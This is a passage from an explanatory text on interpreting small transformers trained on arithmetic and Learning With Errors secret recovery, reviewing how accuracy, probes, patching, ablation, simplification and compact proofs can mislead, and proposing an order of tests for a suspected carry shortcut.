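where the list a₁ to aₙ is random and known, and e is a small random error. If the secret contains only 0s and 1s, it determines which of the known numbers to add. With q = 100, the secret 1, 0, 1, 0 and the list 40, 7, 75, 22, the sum is 40 + 75 = 115. An error of 1 makes it 116, so b is 16.

Researchers train a transformer to predict b from the list, using the same secret throughout. *TAPAS* (2025) points out that a network which predicts better than chance must have learned something about the secret. To extract it, researchers add q/2 to one number and compare the two predictions. Adding 50 to the 40 in the example moves b about halfway around the circle, to 66, while adding 50 to the 7 has no effect. Apart from the errors, the change is

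b′ − b = (q/2) · sᵢ (mod q).

The predictions need to be only roughly right, because the two possible changes, 0 and q/2, are as far apart as residues can be.

This is harder for networks when the sum wraps around the modulus many times, so researchers transform the examples before training to make most of the known numbers smaller. Earlier neural network attacks could recover secrets with at most three nonzero entries in the positions where the numbers stayed large. Alfarano and colleagues raised the limit to eight by using larger training sets and repeating examples. In one test on secrets with four such entries, they recovered three of four secrets when they used 400 million examples once each, and all four when they used each example twice. These secrets were mostly zeros, which makes them easier to recover than unrestricted secrets.

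These networks receive each number as a point on a circle rather than as digits, so they start with the geometry that the Clock networks had to learn.

Saxena and Lauter reported in *How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?* (ICML 2026) that such networks almost never predict b exactly, yet still reveal the secret. Exact accuracy is a poor measure here because the error limits how high it can go. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, as in the experiments of Alfarano and colleagues, it is zero only about 13 percent of the time, so even someone who knew the secret could not predict b exactly more often than that.

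Saxena and Lauter used probes and causal interventions to find the secret in the position vectors, a natural place for it because each entry of the secret determines whether the number at one position is included in the sum. They then added a training penalty that pushes most entries of the position vectors to zero, and could then read the secret directly from the network's weights. These results show that the network learned part of a rule, the selection of which numbers to add, but do not establish how it computes the modular sum.

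## How far each detection method can be trusted

Exact accuracy understates what the networks trained on Learning With Errors had learned, but it can also overstate what a network has learned, because a network whose method fails on rare inputs can still score almost perfectly. Multi-digit addition is useful for studying such mistakes because the answers are easy to check and long carries are clearly the hardest cases. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, then designed tests that could disprove their own explanation.

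These are the main kinds of evidence for a shortcut, each with a case in which it misled researchers or could have done so:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a chosen test set | Whether the network succeeds on those inputs | Which rule it uses | Yudin's network failed on shifted sums, perhaps only because it could not read digits there |
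| Accuracy by a suspected feature | Which inputs are hard | Why they are hard | The chains with the most variable subtrahends were also the rarest in Lin and colleagues' training data |
| Prediction of specific errors | That the outputs follow a particular rule | How the network computes that rule | Two of Shaw and colleagues' parity programs fit the failures of some trained networks equally well |
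| Probes and the logit lens | Where a value is readable | Whether the network uses it there | Aswal and colleagues could read intermediate values more often in a control model that fed no vectors back |
| Activation patching | That an activation affects the answer on the inputs compared | The whole calculation | Added noise made a helpful attention head look harmful in Zhang and Nanda's tests |
| Ablation | That the network needs a component | That a component it can do without is idle | Quirke and colleagues missed heads that had backups |
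| Reading the weights | The exact calculation, in a small network | That no other part of the network matters | Multiplication looked unstructured until Nguyen sorted the residues by discrete logarithm |

### Carries that random tests miss

Quirke and colleagues' networks write the answer from left to right, so they have to work out every carry before they write the first digit. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the leading 1 depends on the last column, where 5 + 8 produces a carry. The other two columns each add up to 9, so they pass the carry on.

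A one-layer network made 12,621 errors in a million five-digit sums. Networks of this kind handle single carries but fail when a carry has to pass through two or more columns. For example, they give 0901 instead of 1001 for 555 + 446. Checking only the next column to the right for a carry gives the same answer. The tens column receives the carry from 5 + 6, but the hundreds column receives none because 5 + 4 in the tens column doesn't produce a carry by itself.

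Random tests contain few long carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to exactly 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. In a five-digit sum, the chance that a carry starts in the last column and passes through all four others is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 45 in a million. A network that failed on all of these sums and no others would still score above 99.99 percent. With ten digits, the chance is about one in two billion, so a million random sums would almost certainly include none.

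Quirke and colleagues made hard cases more common in 60 percent of the training data. They counted a network as accurate if it made fewer than ten errors in a million questions, and 29 of the 46 networks met this standard. Subtraction alone was harder to learn, and only two of the seven networks trained just on it were accurate. In subtraction, a pair of equal digits passes on a borrow just as a pair adding up to 9 passes on a carry in addition.

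From the accurate networks, the researchers worked out an exact method that reads from left to right. Each column gets the value 1 if it produces a carry by itself, 0 if it cannot, and U, for uncertain, if its digits add up to 9. Two neighboring values X and Y then combine as follows:

combine(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise.

For 555 + 448, the values are U, U and 1, which combine to 1, so the answer starts with 1. An automated search found the components this method requires in all 27 accurate networks that could add, but the most detailed causal tests covered only four networks.

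Even an accurate network can contain a shortcut. In a network trained on both operations, the first digit of the question influences an early prediction of the answer's sign, since a subtraction that starts with 8 or 9 is more likely to have a positive result. When this prediction is wrong, later parts of the calculation have to correct it.

### Values that are readable but not used there

Patching showed that Quirke and colleagues' networks take the carry from positions near the end of the question. The equals sign position also holds information about the carry, but the networks do not use it. A researcher who relied on a probe at the equals sign would therefore find the correct carry value but misidentify where the networks get it.

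A weak probe result can also mislead, because a probe can fail on a network that still adds correctly. In networks that add numbers of 10 to 13 digits, the activations for "carry" and "no carry" lay closer together, so linear probes could not reliably locate the source of the carry, even though the networks made almost no errors.

Running a proposed part of the network by itself gives stronger evidence. Exoo and colleagues used probes to argue that the MLP in the second layer does the addition in their problems with variables. They then ran only this MLP and the attention matrices that supply its input, without the mechanism that looks up the variables. These components added 99.94 percent of all pairs of numbers correctly, so they are sufficient for the addition, which a probe alone could not have shown.

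### Three choices that change a patching result

A patching experiment needs a corrupted input, which researchers commonly make by swapping a word or number for a similar one or by adding random noise to its embedding. Zhang and Nanda compared these methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The strongest effect in the middle layers was two to five times as large with noise as with a swap.

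They found a likely reason in another task, where GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom arrived, Ann handed a pen to" with the name that appears only once. On normal sentences, the heads that copy the answer put 58 percent of their attention on the correct name. Swapping a name makes these heads attend to the other person, as they should. Adding noise makes them split their attention between the two names, with 26 percent on one and 21 percent on the other. Noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information, so it can produce effects that are weak evidence of how the model normally works.

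Swapping one number for another in a modular sum avoids the problem with adding noise, because the corrupted sum is still an ordinary input. But noise does not always exaggerate how concentrated the effects are. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps gave more concentrated effects than noise did.

Patching results also depend on the measure used. Probability cannot fall below zero, so it can hide components that make the answer worse. In the names task, the swap reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03, and no patch could lower it by more than that. One head known to hurt performance lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. The head did stand out when the effect was measured by the difference between the two names' logits. On factual questions, the measure also changed where the information appeared to be. The total effect at the last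 word of the subject was 4.33 times that at its middle words when measured by probability, but 1.22 times by logit difference.

Finally, patching several neighboring layers together can inflate an effect. In one comparison by Zhang and Nanda, the peak effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects from patching each layer alone. The layers may work together, or the patch may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow around a single patched layer.

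The results also depend on which part of the input researchers change. In the names task, corrupting the second "Ann" revealed only one of the three main heads that copy the answer, while corrupting the first two names usually revealed all three. Similarly, changing only the first number of a sum may miss components that handle the other numbers.

### Components with backups

Ablating components one at a time can make a redundant component look useless. Quirke and colleagues discovered this when they checked whether their list of important components was complete. They kept only the listed components and replaced every other component's output with its average.

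Like patching, ablation gives results that depend on what replaces the original activation. For a five-digit addition network, the list contained 48 of 152 components, counting the same head at two positions as two. When researchers kept these 48 and replaced the other outputs with averages, the network kept 94 percent of its original accuracy. Keeping 48 random components instead preserved none of it. When the researchers kept the listed components but replaced the other outputs with values from different questions, the network kept only 62 percent.

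The same check exposed a gap in the list of components for a six-digit network that could both add and subtract. With only the listed components, the network kept 89 percent of its accuracy on addition but only about 50 percent on subtractions with positive answers and 37 percent on those with negative answers. The missing components were attention heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow. Patching one of these heads did almost nothing, because others supplied the same information, but patching them as a group changed the answer digit every time. Restoring about ten components raised subtraction accuracy to at least 94 percent of its original level, while restoring the same number at random hardly helped.

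In an eight-digit network, a single head delivered most of this information. Networks can therefore use the same method with different amounts of redundancy, so removing one head is a poor way to measure how much the method depends on that head's information.

### Simplified descriptions that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the simplified networks still behave like the originals on unfamiliar inputs.

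Researchers trained two-layer transformers to complete nested brackets, such as ([{}]), with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The researchers then simplified the network by reducing the vectors that attention compares in the second layer to four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original nearly every time. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. It had kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed.

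Another simplification, by Friedman and colleagues, made each position attend only to the token with the highest attention score. The simplified network matched the original on new patterns at nesting depths seen in training. On more deeply nested sequences, the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so it overstated how well the original generalizes. A simplified network can therefore match the original on one kind of out-of-distribution data without matching it on others.

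The researchers saw similar differences in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. In the worst case, simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 percent for new Java functions and 61 percent for other programming languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the next bracket.

Reducing a network's activations to their main directions can make it look as if the network learned a shortcut. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two main directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Someone who examined only the first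 two directions could wrongly conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

Fitting a formula to the outputs carries a similar risk. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with constant attention, which should favor the Pizza method of modular addition. Yet the Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variation in the network's logits, and the Pizza formula only 86 percent.

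To find out why, they split each ReLU into two parts, using ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. For the logits that came from the absolute value |x| alone, the order reversed, with 99 percent for the Pizza and 85 percent for the Clock. The network did use the Pizza, but it also had a correction. Most hidden units carried a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which added a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

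When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term raises the correct answer's score where the Pizza's own score is weak. The combined logits therefore look like the Clock's. Zhong and colleagues had avoided this confusion by isolating single circles before comparing the formulas.

### Explanations that guarantee an accuracy

A stricter test is to turn an explanation into a proof that the network achieves at least a given accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) calls such a proof compact if it takes much less calculation than trying every input. The proof must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only lower the guaranteed accuracy. Unlike an ordinary ablation, the proof assumes the most damaging values for the parts of the network that the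 explanation leaves out.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, with attention but no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number they attend to. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers proved that, for a network of this kind, it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. They shortened the proof further by using more of their explanation:

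| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also avoid checking every set of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of combined effects | 34.9% | 2 million |

The last two rows differ in how they bound a sum of two effects, f(x, y) + g(y, z), without trying every combination of x, y and z. The crude way adds the two separate minimums, even if they occur at different values of y. Suppose f = y and g = −y, with y between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, which gives a bound of −10. The better estimate first moves the average of g for each y into f:

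min(f + g) ≥ min(f + average of g over z) + min(g − average of g over z).

In this example, it gives exactly 0.

More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, and their guarantees were generally higher for networks that came closer to this. The main obstacle is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

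*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements form 14,400 ordered pairs. One earlier account holds that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them, while a rival account holds that they use cosets to narrow down the answer. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both accounts missed, in which the matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors.

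Their proof starts with an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. It then compares two numbers for each pair of inputs:

- the smallest possible lead of the correct answer over any wrong answer in the idealized network;
- the largest possible change in that lead between the idealized network and the real one.

If the lead is larger than the change, the real network's answer must be correct. The proof based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0 percent for any of the 100 networks. The proof based on the new account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

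For about half the networks, the new account also guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks lacked part of the proposed structure. Excluding the ones that lacked it raised the average guarantee from 50.4 to 91.7 percent. The proofs exposed a gap in the explanation that the earlier descriptions of single units had not shown, because every network fitted those descriptions.

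Causal interventions had been less decisive. The researchers who proposed the coset account had used them to support it, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which that account could not be right, so the results are weak evidence for it. A guarantee of 0 percent does not refute an explanation, because the explanation may be partly right or the proof may give too low a figure. The coset account, for example, does describe real patterns in the weights.

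For modular addition, Yip and colleagues proved a bound on the errors of the Pizza's MLP without trying every pair of numbers. They showed that its hidden units approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. Each hidden unit contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, so more units with evenly spread angles give a better approximation. The actual error was 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency, but the proof could guarantee only that it was below 48 to 70 percent. The explanation was therefore much better than the guarantee suggests. The proof also covers only the MLP's approximation, not the accuracy of the whole network.

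More recent work extends the approach but does not remove its main limits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could build such a proof, though only in principle, from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activations in several layers as combinations of learned features. The proof must allow for errors that arise when several features affect the same MLP unit, and the paper uses the size of these errors to measure how strongly the features interact.

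### An order of tests for a suspected shortcut

Suppose researchers suspect that a network adds ordinary numbers by checking only the next column for a carry. They could proceed as follows:

1. Find inputs on which the two rules disagree. For 555 + 446, full carrying gives 1001 and the shortcut gives 0901.
2. Keep everything else familiar, including the length, position and format of the numbers. A good control is 555 + 444, where every column adds up to 9 but both rules give 0999. If long carries were rare in training, train another network on more of them, because rarity alone could explain the failures.
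3. Examine the wrong answers as well as the accuracy. Many errors like 0901 would support the shortcut, while scattered errors would point to another cause.
4. Use probes or the logit lens to find where the carry from the last column is readable, and treat these places only as candidates.
5. Patch the candidates, using the difference between two logits as the measure. Copying the missing carry from 555 + 444 into a run on 555 + 446 should change the first digit from 1 to 0 if the network carries fully. With the shortcut, the first digit is already 0, and the patch should change only the tens digit. As a control, copy the carry from 555 + 447, which is the same and should change nothing, much as Lin and colleagues kept an intermediate result fixed.
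6. Ablate the components that seem to matter, both singly and in groups. Then keep only those components, replace all the others, and compare the result with that for a random set of the same size. Repeat this on longer numbers and longer carries, since a description that fits the familiar sums may not fit these.
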